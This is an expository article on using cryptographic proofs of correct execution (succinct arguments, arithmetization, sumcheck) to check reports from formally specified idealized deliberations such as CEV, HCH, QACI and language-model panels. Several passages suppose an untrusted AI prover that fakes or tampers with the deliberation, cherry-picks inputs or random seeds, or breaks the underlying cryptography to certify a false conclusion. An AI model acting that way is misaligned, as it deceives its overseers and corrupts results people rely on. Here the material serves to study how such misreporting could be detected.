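# Verifiable computation for formally specified idealized deliberation

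## What a proof of faithful deliberation would certify

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography and complexity theory that studies how one computer can convince another, much weaker one that it ran a given program correctly. It is usually applied to rented servers and blockchains, but it also bears on the idea, found in moral philosophy and AI alignment, that the outcome of an idealized deliberation should decide what is good or what an AI should aim at. An idealized deliberation is a process of reflection under better conditions than actual ones, with more time, information or care. If someone writes this process as a program, whether it produced a reported conclusion becomes a mathematical question to which the methods of verifiable computation apply.

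Suppose an AI system simulates ten people discussing for a thousand years what humanity should do with its future. At the end, the AI reports that the ten agreed on a conclusion, y. The run took so much computing power that repeating it is impractical. A government, or one person with a laptop, has to decide whether to trust the report. The AI may have simulated the ten people exactly as agreed. It may also have stopped after a simulated week and written y itself, altered one participant's memory in year 400, or had a hardware fault that nobody noticed.

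*Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, by Walfish and Blumberg, reviews the usual remedies for an untrusted computer with cloud services in mind. These remedies fit this case badly. Replication means that several operators run the same program and compare results. That would take too much computation here, and it assumes that failures are independent, although copies of the same software on the same hardware tend to fail together. Auditing means redoing a small sample of the work, which catches errors only if they are fairly common. If the AI had saved the state of the simulation at the start of every simulated day, an auditor could rerun one day at random, but the chance of picking a single tampered day would be about one in 365,000. One tampered day might be enough to change the course of the whole discussion. Trusted hardware requires trusting whoever built it. Walfish and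 Blumberg's alternative is for the untrusted party to return a proof with the result, which takes little work to check compared with redoing the computation. The check requires no assumptions about how the computer might fail, because it tests for correct behavior and exposes any departure from it.

### Why anyone would defer to the outcome

People who would give y authority usually start from the difficulty of saying directly what is good. Nobody has produced a complete and agreed list, and earlier generations were confident of moral views that now look abominable. Indirect normativity responds to this difficulty by specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. This definition comes from *Indirect normativity* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an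 essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog, defines the utility of a possible world as how good Christiano would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The theory in *normative extrapolated volition* is closer still to a program. It holds that someone who asks what is right is asking for the result of running a certain logical function, which extends the person's present way of deciding in directions such as "What if I knew more?"

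The long reflection is a related proposal for a whole civilization. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that humanity, once it has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, should spend a long time working out what is of value before it does anything irreversible with the universe's resources. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of its length, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. It also gives the main criticism, which is that removing the risks would itself involve making many of the irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to make. As Ord and MacAskill describe it, actual societies would do the reflecting, so no proof system applies, but one could apply to a simulated reflection.

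Another argument for deferring to the deliberators appeals to expertise. Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, as summarized on the EA Forum, holds that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs whenever feasible, because they are more likely to be true than human ones. A weaker form of this argument applies to ten simulated people who, though not a superintelligence, have had a thousand years to think.

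These are all reasons to defer to the outcome of the process, but not to a report of that outcome from a party that might be lying or mistaken. A proof would help establish that such a report is accurate.

### The statement and the terms for proving it

The statement to be proved has a fixed form:

> Program P on input x outputs y within T steps.

P is the program that formally specifies the deliberation. The input x contains everything P starts from: the descriptions of the ten people, the library they can consult, and any random numbers the simulation uses. The random numbers must be in x because the statement makes sense only if P and x together determine y. The statement includes the bound T because some programs never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. Given T, anyone with enough resources could check the statement by running P on x for up to T steps. T adds little to the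 statement's length, since even 10^30 takes only about a hundred binary digits to write. The statement can therefore be short even if the computation is astronomically long, provided that P is short and that x is either short or replaced by a brief fingerprint.

The *prover*, here the AI, runs P and produces the proof. The *verifier*, here the person with the laptop, checks the proof with far less computing power.

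The *trace* is the full record of the computation's intermediate states. In the example, it would hold the condition of all ten simulated people and their surroundings at every step for a thousand years. Walfish and Blumberg, who call it the transcript, point out that the trace is already a kind of proof. If y is the wrong output, no valid trace ends in y, so a verifier who checked every line and found no mistake could be certain of y. But checking every line would take as much work as running P, so the laptop's owner needs a way to become confident that a valid trace exists while reading almost none of it.

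Two requirements define a proof system for this purpose, and Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, sets them out for the case of a business that rents a cloud provider's machines. *Completeness* means that an honest prover succeeds: if the AI really ran P on x, got y and followed the protocol, the laptop accepts. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover almost always fails. The "almost" has an exact meaning. A system has *soundness error* ε if, for every false statement and every strategy the prover might adopt,

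> Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ ε.

The probability here comes from the verifier's own random choices. In the simplest systems the verifier puts a series of unpredictable challenges to the prover, and a prover who has invented y cannot prepare consistent answers to all the challenges that might come. For the AI in the example, ε limits the chance of slipping an invented conclusion past the laptop. (It is not the chance that an accepted conclusion is false, which also depends on how likely the AI was to cheat in the first place.)

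Repeating the check shrinks the error (Goldreich, *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, 2008). If one round lets a false statement through with probability at most 1/2, and the verifier runs 80 rounds with fresh random choices and accepts only when every round succeeds, the bound drops to 2^−80, less than one in 10^24. Almost any other failure of the arrangement is then far more likely than a false statement passing by chance.

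Strictly speaking, a *proof* is sound against any prover, however powerful, while an *argument* is sound only against provers with limited computing power. In loose usage, "proof" covers both. False statements can have convincing arguments, but finding one takes an infeasible amount of computation, typically because the prover would first have to break a cryptosystem. The distinction is a technicality for most uses, but it matters more here because the prover is assumed to be among the most powerful computers in the world. An AI that had secretly broken the cryptography underlying an argument could certify any y it chose.

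A proof is *succinct* if it is much shorter, and much faster to check, than the computation it concerns. The AI's proof might be a file small enough to email and quick enough to check on a phone. Thaler similarly describes a cell phone that monitors a powerful and possibly malicious supercomputer.

A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves. Suppose the ten simulated people are copies of living volunteers, made from detailed brain scans. The AI could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the public that the copies reached y, without publishing the scans or the copies' private conversations.

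Keeping x private requires care in choosing the statement to prove, because the public would hold only a digest of x, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from it. Very many possible inputs share any one digest, so the claim "some input with this digest leads P to output y" could be true even if the volunteers' input does not lead P to output y. The public needs a *proof of knowledge*, which establishes that the prover, here the AI, has such an input. If finding two inputs with the same digest is infeasible, as the designers of hash functions intend, then the AI's input is the one that the volunteers supplied.

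A proof whose soundness depends on surprise challenges convinces only the party that issues them. A ministry that had questioned the AI could show its citizens the record of the exchange, but they would have to trust that the ministry had not arranged the questions with the AI beforehand. A conclusion about humanity's future would presumably need the assent of many people who do not trust one another. They would want a non-interactive proof, which is a single message that anyone can check.

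### Four separate questions

A report of the form "the ten people concluded y" can go wrong in several places, and a proof guards only one of them. The questions to keep apart are these:

1. Did the prover execute P correctly?
2. Did someone fix x and the random choices fairly?
3. Can anyone run P at all?
4. Does P express what its authors meant?

Proof systems can establish whether a computation was executed as specified. They do this very well in principle, and in the last fifteen years or so they have also become practical for computations of modest size. Thaler recalls that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years even on very short computations. In *Design and Implementation of a Toy STARK-Based Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machine*, a January 2026 master's thesis at the University of Turku, Rudnevkii describes zero-knowledge virtual machines,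 which prove runs of ordinary programs, as a practical tool whose proofs take significantly less computation to check than rerunning the program.

The proof would not certify that the input was fair, because the statement concerns whatever x the prover used. If the AI was free to pick the ten people, it could pick ten who already leaned toward y, simulate them perfectly and produce a valid proof. If the procedure took less compute, the AI could also try a thousand sets of random numbers and report only the most favorable run.

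Whether anyone can run P depends partly on computing resources, because producing a proof takes more computation than running P alone. Some procedures cannot be run at all, since a precise definition can still call for a computation that no physical machine could finish. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) offered what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. Precision of that sort gives a statement about P a truth value, but building a proof also requires a trace of the computation, which a definition does not supply.

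Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Report*, distinguish two problems with confusingly similar names. Program verification checks whether a program does what it should by comparing it with a second, higher-level description of the task. Verifiable computation takes the program as given and checks only whether the prover's execution is consistent with it. The field's vocabulary blurs this distinction. Rudnevkii, for instance, writes that zero-knowledge virtual machines verify "program correctness", although the guarantee is that a program ran as written.

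For a tax calculation, the second description is the tax code. For an idealized deliberation, it may be only an informal idea of good reflection, which no machine can compare with P line by line. The *specification gap* is the difference between the formal procedure and what it was intended to mean. The stakes are high if the outcome is to govern everything. Christiano remarks in the essay on Arbital that a reflective process must meet a much higher standard to be entrusted with the entire future than to work out the consequences of actions today.

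### Checking the run and checking the conclusion

A proof of faithful deliberation would certify only that the deliberation reached y, not that y is correct. A program whose single instruction prints y also has a valid proof that it outputs y within one step, but that proof gives nobody a reason to change their mind about ethics. The proof for the thousand-year simulation is of the same kind and contains no argument that y is morally right. A P with a bias toward cruelty, faithfully executed, would yield an equally valid proof.

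The cryptographic proof establishes only that P output y on x. Anyone who follows y because of the proof therefore also assumes that people ought to follow whatever P outputs on x. Support for that assumption has to come from moral philosophy and from examining P and x.

For many computations, such a proof hardly matters because the user can test the output directly. If a program outputs the factors of a large number, the user can multiply them together to check the answer without knowing how the program found them. Moral conclusions have no such test that everyone accepts. If they did, there would be little need to simulate ten people for a thousand years. The authority of y depends on how it was produced, so evidence about that process is valuable.

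The ten people could include their reasons in y, and readers could weigh those reasons in the ordinary way. This would help somewhat, but after a thousand years of discussion, their reasons may rest on so much earlier argument that no outsider could follow them in a lifetime.

The proof is most useful when y is unwelcome. Suppose the ten conclude something that most people alive find repugnant. Without a proof, the natural explanation is that the AI tampered with the run, and the public would be sensible to ignore the result. A valid proof with a tiny soundness error almost rules out that explanation, as long as any cryptographic assumptions behind it hold. The public then has to decide whether P or x was flawed, or whether most people alive are mistaken.

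## Deliberation procedures that have been specified formally

A proof of execution needs a program, an input and a run that ends. Since 2004, several people have tried to specify an idealized deliberation, and the results range from a loose description to scripts that anyone could start on a few rented graphics cards. Most of these people wanted a goal for an AI and weren't trying to produce anything provable. An AI can pursue a goal even if it cannot compute it, by making educated guesses about it.

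A proposal is *computable* if some program would reach its output after finitely many steps. This is a weak requirement, because the number of steps may be too large for any physical computer to carry out.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, since he would choose B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity and to far harder questions. It is what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

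The input is whatever the AI knows about people, perhaps including a complete readout of each person's brain, along with other facts such as which box holds the diamond. The output is an account of what those people want. Yudkowsky calls the process that turns the input into the output the *dynamic*. The paper describes how the dynamic should behave but doesn't define it. The dynamic should track *spread* (how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are), *muddle* (how far they contradict one another) and *distance* (how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now). When it combines different people's wishes, it should consider how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

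Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and gives no formula for any of them. Two programmers could both follow the paper faithfully, weigh muddle against strength of feeling differently, and reach opposite conclusions about what humanity wants. Each could still prove that their own program had run correctly.

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to write the dynamic by hand, a task the paper calls "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for ordinary programming. The plan was to teach an intelligent AI to extrapolate. A trained AI is also a program, so a proof could show that it was run correctly, but the paper offers no test of whether the AI had learned the right thing. Yudkowsky concedes that the label guarantees nothing, since one could also apply it to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment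 target)* restates the conditions more plainly (people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, and have better self-control) but does not specify the dynamic any further.

In the 2004 paper, if humanity's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI is supposed to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. A program for deliberation likewise needs an output that means "no conclusion". Otherwise its simulated participants will have to give a conclusion even if they have not reached one.

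### A human with an unlimited computer

Christiano's formalization, published on April 21, 2012, uses a person in place of Yudkowsky's dynamic. Its two main components are H, a mathematical description of one human being, and T, an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. T could be a Turing machine or a version of Python that never runs out of memory. H types commands into T, reads the results, thinks, types again, and eventually submits a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible.

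The number can depend on how the AI behaves, even though a fixed mathematical process determines it, because H can use T to simulate worlds like Earth, including the AI, and set the number accordingly. Christiano expected H to begin by building a pleasant environment and then a community of colleagues, made from copies of H or from people found in simulated worlds. H could choose to set up the thousand-year discussion among ten people.

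The definition selects as H a model that fits either a record of what a person perceives and does or a scan of the person's brain. In the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later described this as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". The simplest model is roughly the shortest program that reproduces the data. The length of that program is the data's *Kolmogorov complexity*, which no algorithm can compute in general. Suppose a 500-bit program reproduces the recordings after an hour, while a 400-bit program is still running. The 400-bit program may eventually stop and output the same recordings, or it may run forever. Until someone rules out the first possibility, nobody can know that the 500-bit program is the shortest.

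T causes a second difficulty, because H might start a program that never finishes. Christiano was willing to interrupt commands that had run for, say, a million years, but he ultimately wanted H to be able to run programs that require arbitrarily large amounts of computation, which rules out any fixed cutoff.

Christiano did not think the proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The proposal also gives a prover no computation to run, because neither finding H nor operating T is guaranteed to terminate.

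### Source code for a computer that cannot exist

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, released in 2019, consists of actual code. Ku wrote it in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the project, assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. These models are the inputs. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lays out what the code does with them:

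1. For each brain, it looks for the decision algorithm that the brain implements, in terms of beliefs and preferences. A candidate has to match the brain's causal workings: translating a brain state into a mental state and then working out the decision must give the same result as letting the brain run and then translating. Among the candidates, the code favors those that compress the brain's behavior well and make the person come out coherent and rational.
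2. It simulates all possible continuations of each person, meaning all the ways the person might go on to develop. It then combines the continuations' values into one utility function (a ranking of outcomes). A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if it is still recognizably the same agent, and if it better satisfies the person's own standards for deciding what to value.
3. It translates everyone's utility functions into terms of events in the world, so that they are comparable, and combines them with a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's rankings into one.

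The output is a single goal function for an AI. The deliberation in step 2 is done by a crowd of one person's possible future selves, who never talk to one another. Ku preferred this to relying on a chosen human, as Christiano's proposal does. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku argues that even the most virtuous people in history look seriously flawed in hindsight, so hoping to pick an exception is not much of a solution.

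Ku knew of only one uncomputable element in the code, the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity, and thought a finite approximation could replace it. The rest should be computable, though Ku describes its complexity as "super-duper exponentially exponential". This is plausible because the code considers a brain's responses to all possible inputs. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the number of possible brain states would be 2 to the power of 86 billion.

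Ku remarked that programs meant for an infinitely powerful computer are hard to test on current machines, and had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, generally the easier ones. Readers can still find mistakes by inspecting the code. One commenter noticed that the social welfare function ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it could not be used to compare a middling outcome with a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles instead.

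### QACI: finding the deliberator inside the universe

Christiano and Ku both start from data about brains. In 2023 Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of Orthogonal, an alignment research group, published QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a formalization that starts from a computer file. A researcher actually receives a file containing a question, works on it for some time, and saves a file containing an answer. The AI's goal then refers to the answer the researcher would have saved if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

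To turn this into mathematics, Leake and Persson have to pick the researcher's file out of a description of the whole universe. They consider every possible initial state of a universe, giving more weight to simple ones, and follow the laws of physics forward from each. Within the resulting worlds, they consider pairs of programs, giving more weight to simple and fast pairs. The first program extracts the question file from the state of the world, and the second replaces it with a different file of the same length. They then follow the altered world forward until it contains an answer file. An unusual string of bits attached to the answer serves as a signature that distinguishes it from other data.

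The answer is text, which the definition evaluates as a formula. The result should be a function that scores each available action, and the AI looks for an action with a high expected score over all these hypotheses. Since the formula can contain new questions for the researcher, the first interval can lead to many more. Short stretches of work can therefore add up to a long reflection, with each researcher reading what an earlier one wrote.

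QACI needs only the question file and two large bodies of data that help the AI work out where in the universe it is. Leake and Persson suggest that the data include the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. The computation is difficult because it adds up contributions from infinitely many possible universes and relies on a measure of simplicity related to Kolmogorov complexity. The extracting and replacing programs must also halt on every input, and no algorithm can decide in general which programs do.

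A few parts are also unfinished. The signature function has to be infeasible for the AI to compute by any means, yet feasible for people to compute outside the AI. Leake and Persson list such requirements but do not supply a function that meets them. They have not decided how to combine different scoring functions, and mention simple averaging and a form of bargaining as options.

QACI's defenders don't see uncomputability as a serious problem. In Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, one character objects that the universe is uncomputable. Another replies that a capable AI would make reasonable guesses, much as people guess what someone in the next room is thinking without simulating the world from the Big Bang. *The formal goal is a pointer* likewise accepts a process that is "intractable and uncomputable", provided that an AI can tell where the process would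 lead. Guessing the result may be good enough for a goal, but it doesn't give a prover an execution trace to work from.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", has the shortest definition of these procedures. A person, Hugh, answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers Hugh's own questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. The input is a question and a model of Hugh, and the output is the first Hugh's answer. *Humans Consulting HCH* calls this the best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also "pretty problematic".

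Without a limit, the procedure may have no answer. Suppose that when Hugh is asked a certain yes-or-no question, he always asks the machine the same question and then gives the opposite answer. The machine is supposed to give the same answer as Hugh, so no consistent answer exists.

A depth limit removes the paradox. Let each copy ask at most b questions, and let the copies at depth d answer without any help. There are then at most b^d copies at the bottom, and the total number of calls to the model of Hugh is at most

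> 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1), for b greater than 1.

With b = 10 and d = 8, the tree contains 111,111,111 calls. If Hugh gets an hour to think on each call, that is about 12,700 years of thought, somewhat more than ten people produce in a thousand years. But the deliberation takes a different form, because no copy thinks for more than an hour and copies can pass what they learn up the tree only through short answers.

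The depth limit also changes the results. In the contrary example, if the unaided Hugh at the bottom says yes, the one above him says no, the next says yes, and the final answer depends on whether d is even or odd. Few real questions will behave this way, but a conclusion that flips between d = 8 and d = 9 should be given little weight. Checking for such flips by comparing nearby depths takes little computation relative to running the deepest tree.

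Because no exact model of Hugh exists, Christiano proposed realizable variants of HCH that use a prediction algorithm, M, in place of the exact model. Each answer is M's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting the same M-based system. Christiano expected this to predict less well than having M predict the final answer of true HCH in a single step, but to be easier to build. If M is a language model, depth-limited HCH is an ordinary program. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a related use of a powerful predictor, in which a machine approximates a function that returns the right answer to any question, uses it to find out what the machine should do, and does that.

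### Panels of language models

Language models can also deliberate without a tree. A script gives several models the same question, passes messages between them for a fixed number of rounds, and records the final verdict. The models can answer without a persona or imitate particular people, prompted with those people's interviews and writings. The inputs are the model weights, the instructions, the question and the random numbers used to choose each word. Researchers have run such panels on moral questions many thousands of times.

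*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested whether discussion changes the moral judgments of six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. In the solo condition, a model considered a moral dilemma alone and rated how acceptable it was to violate a moral duty to increase overall welfare. In the group condition, two or three agents discussed the same kind of dilemma for six rounds. In each round, every agent responded to the conversation, reconsidered its position if that seemed warranted, and gave a new rating. Afterwards, each agent reflected privately and gave a final score. The groups were more utilitarian than the individuals, rating such violations as more acceptable.

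The experiment cannot show whether this shift was progress through reflection, because dilemmas of this kind have no agreed right answers to score it against. The agents may have talked one another out of an unreflective squeamishness, or into ignoring something important. Either way, discussion did more than give the same judge extra time. Anyone who specifies a deliberation has to decide how much of it should be conversation, and that choice can push the outcome in a known direction.

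The order of speaking also matters. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In some debates the three models answered simultaneously in each round, while in others they took turns, so later speakers had seen the earlier verdicts. Across more than 30,000 debates, the models behaved very differently under the two protocols. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe this behavior in terms of inertia (sticking to one's verdict) and conformity (moving toward the others' verdicts).

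Few philosophers who appeal to idealized deliberation say whether the participants should speak in turn, but a program has to specify this. Two panels with the same members, question and number of rounds could reach different verdicts because only one of them has its members speak in turn. Newer models have surpassed all those used in these two experiments and may be less easily swayed, but that would have to be tested again for each panel.

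These panels are close to ideal as formal objects. Three agents who discuss for six rounds and then reflect privately make 18 contributions and 3 final statements, or 21 in all. If each is at most 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 10^15 arithmetic operations to write them and somewhat more to read the conversation, so the bound T is known before the run starts. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen2.5, but only OpenAI has those of GPT-4.1.

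The panels can hardly be called *idealized* deliberation. Twenty-one short statements by language models fall far short of ten people reflecting for a thousand years, and few people would let the result determine humanity's future.

### How the proposals compare

| Procedure | Program or definition | Computable | Step bound known in advance | Inputs obtainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Neither; informal description | Not settled by the description | No | No; may need brain readouts |
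| Human H with unlimited computer T | Mathematical definition | No | No | Recordings of a person, yes |
| MetaEthical.AI | Source code for an unlimited computer | Yes, in Ku's view, once an approximation replaces Kolmogorov complexity | None published; any bound would be astronomical | No; needs full causal models of the world and of brains |
| QACI | Mathematical definition, partly unfinished | No | No | Yes; files and large data sets |
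| HCH without a depth limit | Mathematical definition | Not in general | No | No; needs an exact model of a person |
| HCH with depth d and predictor M | Executable program | Yes | Yes, if each call to M has a limit | Yes, if M is an existing model |
| Panel of language models | Executable program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two rows describe something a prover could run today. The bound in the fourth column need not be fixed in advance, because the prover can count the steps after a run ends and fill in T. MetaEthical.AI with Ku's approximation would therefore be provable in principle on a computer that could finish the run. H with T and QACI would need changes to their definitions, because their outputs depend on facts that no finite run can establish in general, such as whether some shorter program will ever stop.

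### Cutting a definition down to a program

With a **step limit**, the program gives up on any subtask after N steps and continues with a marker for "no answer". For Christiano's proposal, this means limiting both the steps for each command that H types into T and the number of commands, so the run is certain to end. But H can then no longer settle questions that take more than N steps, an ability Christiano wanted H to have. H may also deliberate differently as a deadline approaches, perhaps submitting a half-considered number in the last hour rather than none. N also becomes part of the specification. If the run yields one conclusion at N = 10^12 and another at N = 10^15, the choice of N determines the conclusion, possibly without the person who chose it knowing.

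**A search limit** restricts the search for the simplest model of a person to programs of up to L bits, each run for at most t steps, so the search takes at most about 2^(L+1) × t steps. The result is the shortest program that reproduces the recordings *within t steps*, which may not be the shortest overall. In the earlier example, a limit of one hour would rule out the 400-bit program and select the 500-bit one. Excluding slow programs may be an improvement. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that the simplest account of a person's behavior might essentially describe the entire universe, and a strict time limit would exclude any account that had to simulate the universe to get to the person.

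Exhaustive search is still infeasible at any useful size. At L = 300 there are about 4 × 10^90 candidates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a model of a person would need far more than 300 bits. Proving that a model is the simplest is also much harder than proving that it reproduces the recordings, because the second proof requires running only that model, while the first would in general require running every shorter one. The practical alternative is to accept a model that fits well, such as a neural network trained on the recordings, even if it is not the simplest. The definition then no longer determines a single model, since many different networks will fit the data about equally well.

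**A fixed person-model** removes the search. Someone trains or builds a model beforehand, publishes its digest and makes it part of the input x. Of the three cuts, this one does most to make the procedure runnable. It also changes whose judgment counts, because the definition now refers to a particular file instead of to a person through whichever model best accounts for their behavior. If the file gets the person's attitude to animals wrong, the procedure will faithfully work out the consequences of the wrong attitude, even if the file is accurate in other respects.

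Christiano gives some reason to think the loss is tolerable. In *What is paul-boxing?* he says that the boxed human "was never necessary", and that the more important idea was to extrapolate by seeing what a person would do in a favorable environment. He also recommends using an imperfect description of a person only to give an indirect instruction, such as to find out what people want and ask them when the time comes. A model with some wrong opinions might still give that instruction. The argument is weaker when people intend to adopt the deliberation's conclusion directly, because the model's mistaken opinions can then end up in y.

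QACI needs all three cuts. A single fixed model of the researcher replaces the weighted search through universes, and the researcher's formulas have to be programs with a step limit. This leaves only a simulated person who answers questions and can pass further questions to copies, which is close to depth-limited HCH. MetaEthical.AI would instead need to replace all possible continuations of a person with a random sample of them. Sampling introduces statistical error and makes the result depend on random numbers, which then have to be included in x. CEV can't be cut down until someone writes its dynamic.

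For Christiano's 2012 proposal, the three cuts together might give a program like this:

> Load the person-model with digest h. Connect it to a Python interpreter that stops any command after 10^12 steps. Let the two exchange messages of at most 1,000 tokens each for at most one million turns. Output the first number the model submits as final. If it submits none, output "undecided".

A prover with enough hardware can run this and prove the result. Three of its numbers are arbitrary, and the digest stands for a model that only approximates the person. The interpreter would also run out of time on many of the simulations H was supposed to run, including any simulation of a world like Earth.

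## How a long computation is reduced to a short check

A prover today could run a panel of language models, or depth-limited HCH with a language model in place of the person. A thousand-year discussion among simulated people remains hypothetical because nobody can yet simulate a whole human brain. In each case the trace is far too long for a weak verifier to read, and it can't generally be condensed into a shorter written proof. MIT's lecture notes *the sum-check protocol* explain that researchers do not believe every computation of T steps has a conventional proof much shorter than T. Proof systems avoid this limit by letting the verifier make random choices and accept a tiny chance of error.

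### Turning a trace into equations

*Arithmetization* rewrites the claim that a program ran correctly as equations between polynomials over a finite field. One finite field consists of the integers from 0 to 96 with arithmetic modulo 97, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder on division by 97. Because 97 is prime, division by any element except 0 is also possible.

Take a program that holds a single number s and at each step replaces it with s² + 1. Starting from 3, four steps give this trace:

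> 3, 10, 4, 17, 96

For example, 10² + 1 is 101, which leaves 4, and 17² + 1 is 290, which leaves 96. Call the entries s₀ to s₄. The program turns 3 into 96 in four steps exactly when some list of numbers satisfies all of these equations:

> s₀ = 3
> sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ² − 1 = 0, for i = 0, 1, 2, 3
> s₄ = 96

Larger programs need more equations, but each equation can stay just as simple. Walfish and Blumberg show how this works for a computer's logic gates. If an AND gate takes in bits z₁ and z₂ and outputs z₃, then z₃ − z₁z₂ equals 0 exactly when the gate worked correctly. A circuit of logic gates can carry out any program whose running time has a known limit, so a simulated conversation becomes a very long list of short equations.

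### Making one false step visible everywhere

Testing a few equations at random has the same weakness as auditing a few simulated days. If a prover falsifies one step in a million, a random test finds it with probability one in a million, and a thousand tests raise that only to about one in a thousand. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020) describes such a prover, who computes honestly up to some point, jumps to a state of its choosing, and computes honestly from there.

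Encoding the trace as a polynomial spreads such an error out. Exactly one polynomial A(t) of degree at most 4 passes through the five points (0, 3), (1, 10), (2, 4), (3, 17) and (4, 96). The encoding consists of its values at all 97 elements of the field, and the first five values are the trace. A prover who wants to claim that the output is 50 needs a different polynomial, whose first five values are 3, 10, 4, 17 and 50. Two different polynomials of degree at most 4 can agree at no more than four points, and these two already agree at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their encodings therefore differ in the other 93 places, even though the traces differ in only one.

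The general rule is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, states for polynomials in any number of variables. If p and q are different polynomials of total degree at most d, and r is a random point, then

> Pr[p(r) = q(r)] ≤ d / |F|,

where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

The verifier does not know A, so it cannot compare the prover's polynomial with the right one. It can test whether the polynomial obeys the step rule. Let C(t) = A(t+1) − A(t)² − 1. If all four steps are correct, C is 0 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which means that C is a multiple of Z(t) = t(t−1)(t−2)(t−3). The prover computes the quotient, a polynomial Q with C = Z·Q. The verifier then picks a random r, asks for A(r), A(r+1) and Q(r), and tests whether

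> A(r+1) − A(r)² − 1 = Z(r) · Q(r).

At r = 5, an honest prover answers 12, 36 and 29. The left side is 36 − 144 − 1 = −109. On the right, Z(5) is 120, which is 23 modulo 97, and 23 × 29 = 667. Both sides equal 85 modulo 97, so the test passes. The verifier also asks for A(0) and A(4) to confirm the input and the output.

If any step is false, no Q makes the two sides the same polynomial. Both sides have degree at most 8, so they agree at no more than 8 of the 97 points, and the false trace passes with probability at most 8.2%. A longer trace needs a larger field. For a million steps of the same rule modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, the degree is at most two million and the field has about 2.3 × 10^18 elements, which puts the bound below one in a trillion. The verifier still asks for only five values. (Computing Z(r) as a product of a million factors would spoil the saving, so practical systems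 place the trace at points for which Z has a short formula.)

The test works only if the prover fixes A and Q before learning r and both have low degree. A prover allowed to use any table of values could write down the false trace and then choose each Q(r) to make the equation hold. The test would then fail at only one point. Proof systems differ mainly in how they enforce these two conditions.

### The sumcheck protocol

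One way to impose them is by conversation. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With v variables the sum has 2^v terms, but the verifier evaluates the polynomial only once. Take this polynomial, again modulo 97:

> g(x, y, z) = xy + 3yz + x²z

Its values at the eight settings add up to 10. An honest prover claims 10, and the conversation goes as follows.

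1. The prover adds up g over y and z but leaves x as a variable, and sends the result, 2x² + 2x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. It then picks a random x, say 5, where the polynomial equals 63. The claim is now that the sum of g(5, y, z) over y and z is 63.
2. The prover adds up g(5, y, z) over z alone and sends 13y + 25. The values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 38, which add up to 63. The verifier picks y = 20, where the polynomial equals 285, or 91 modulo 97.
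3. The prover sends g(5, 20, z), which is 85z + 3. The values 3 and 88 add up to 91. The verifier picks z = 7, where the polynomial equals 598, or 16.
4. The verifier computes g(5, 20, 7) without help. It is 695, which also leaves 16, so the verifier accepts.

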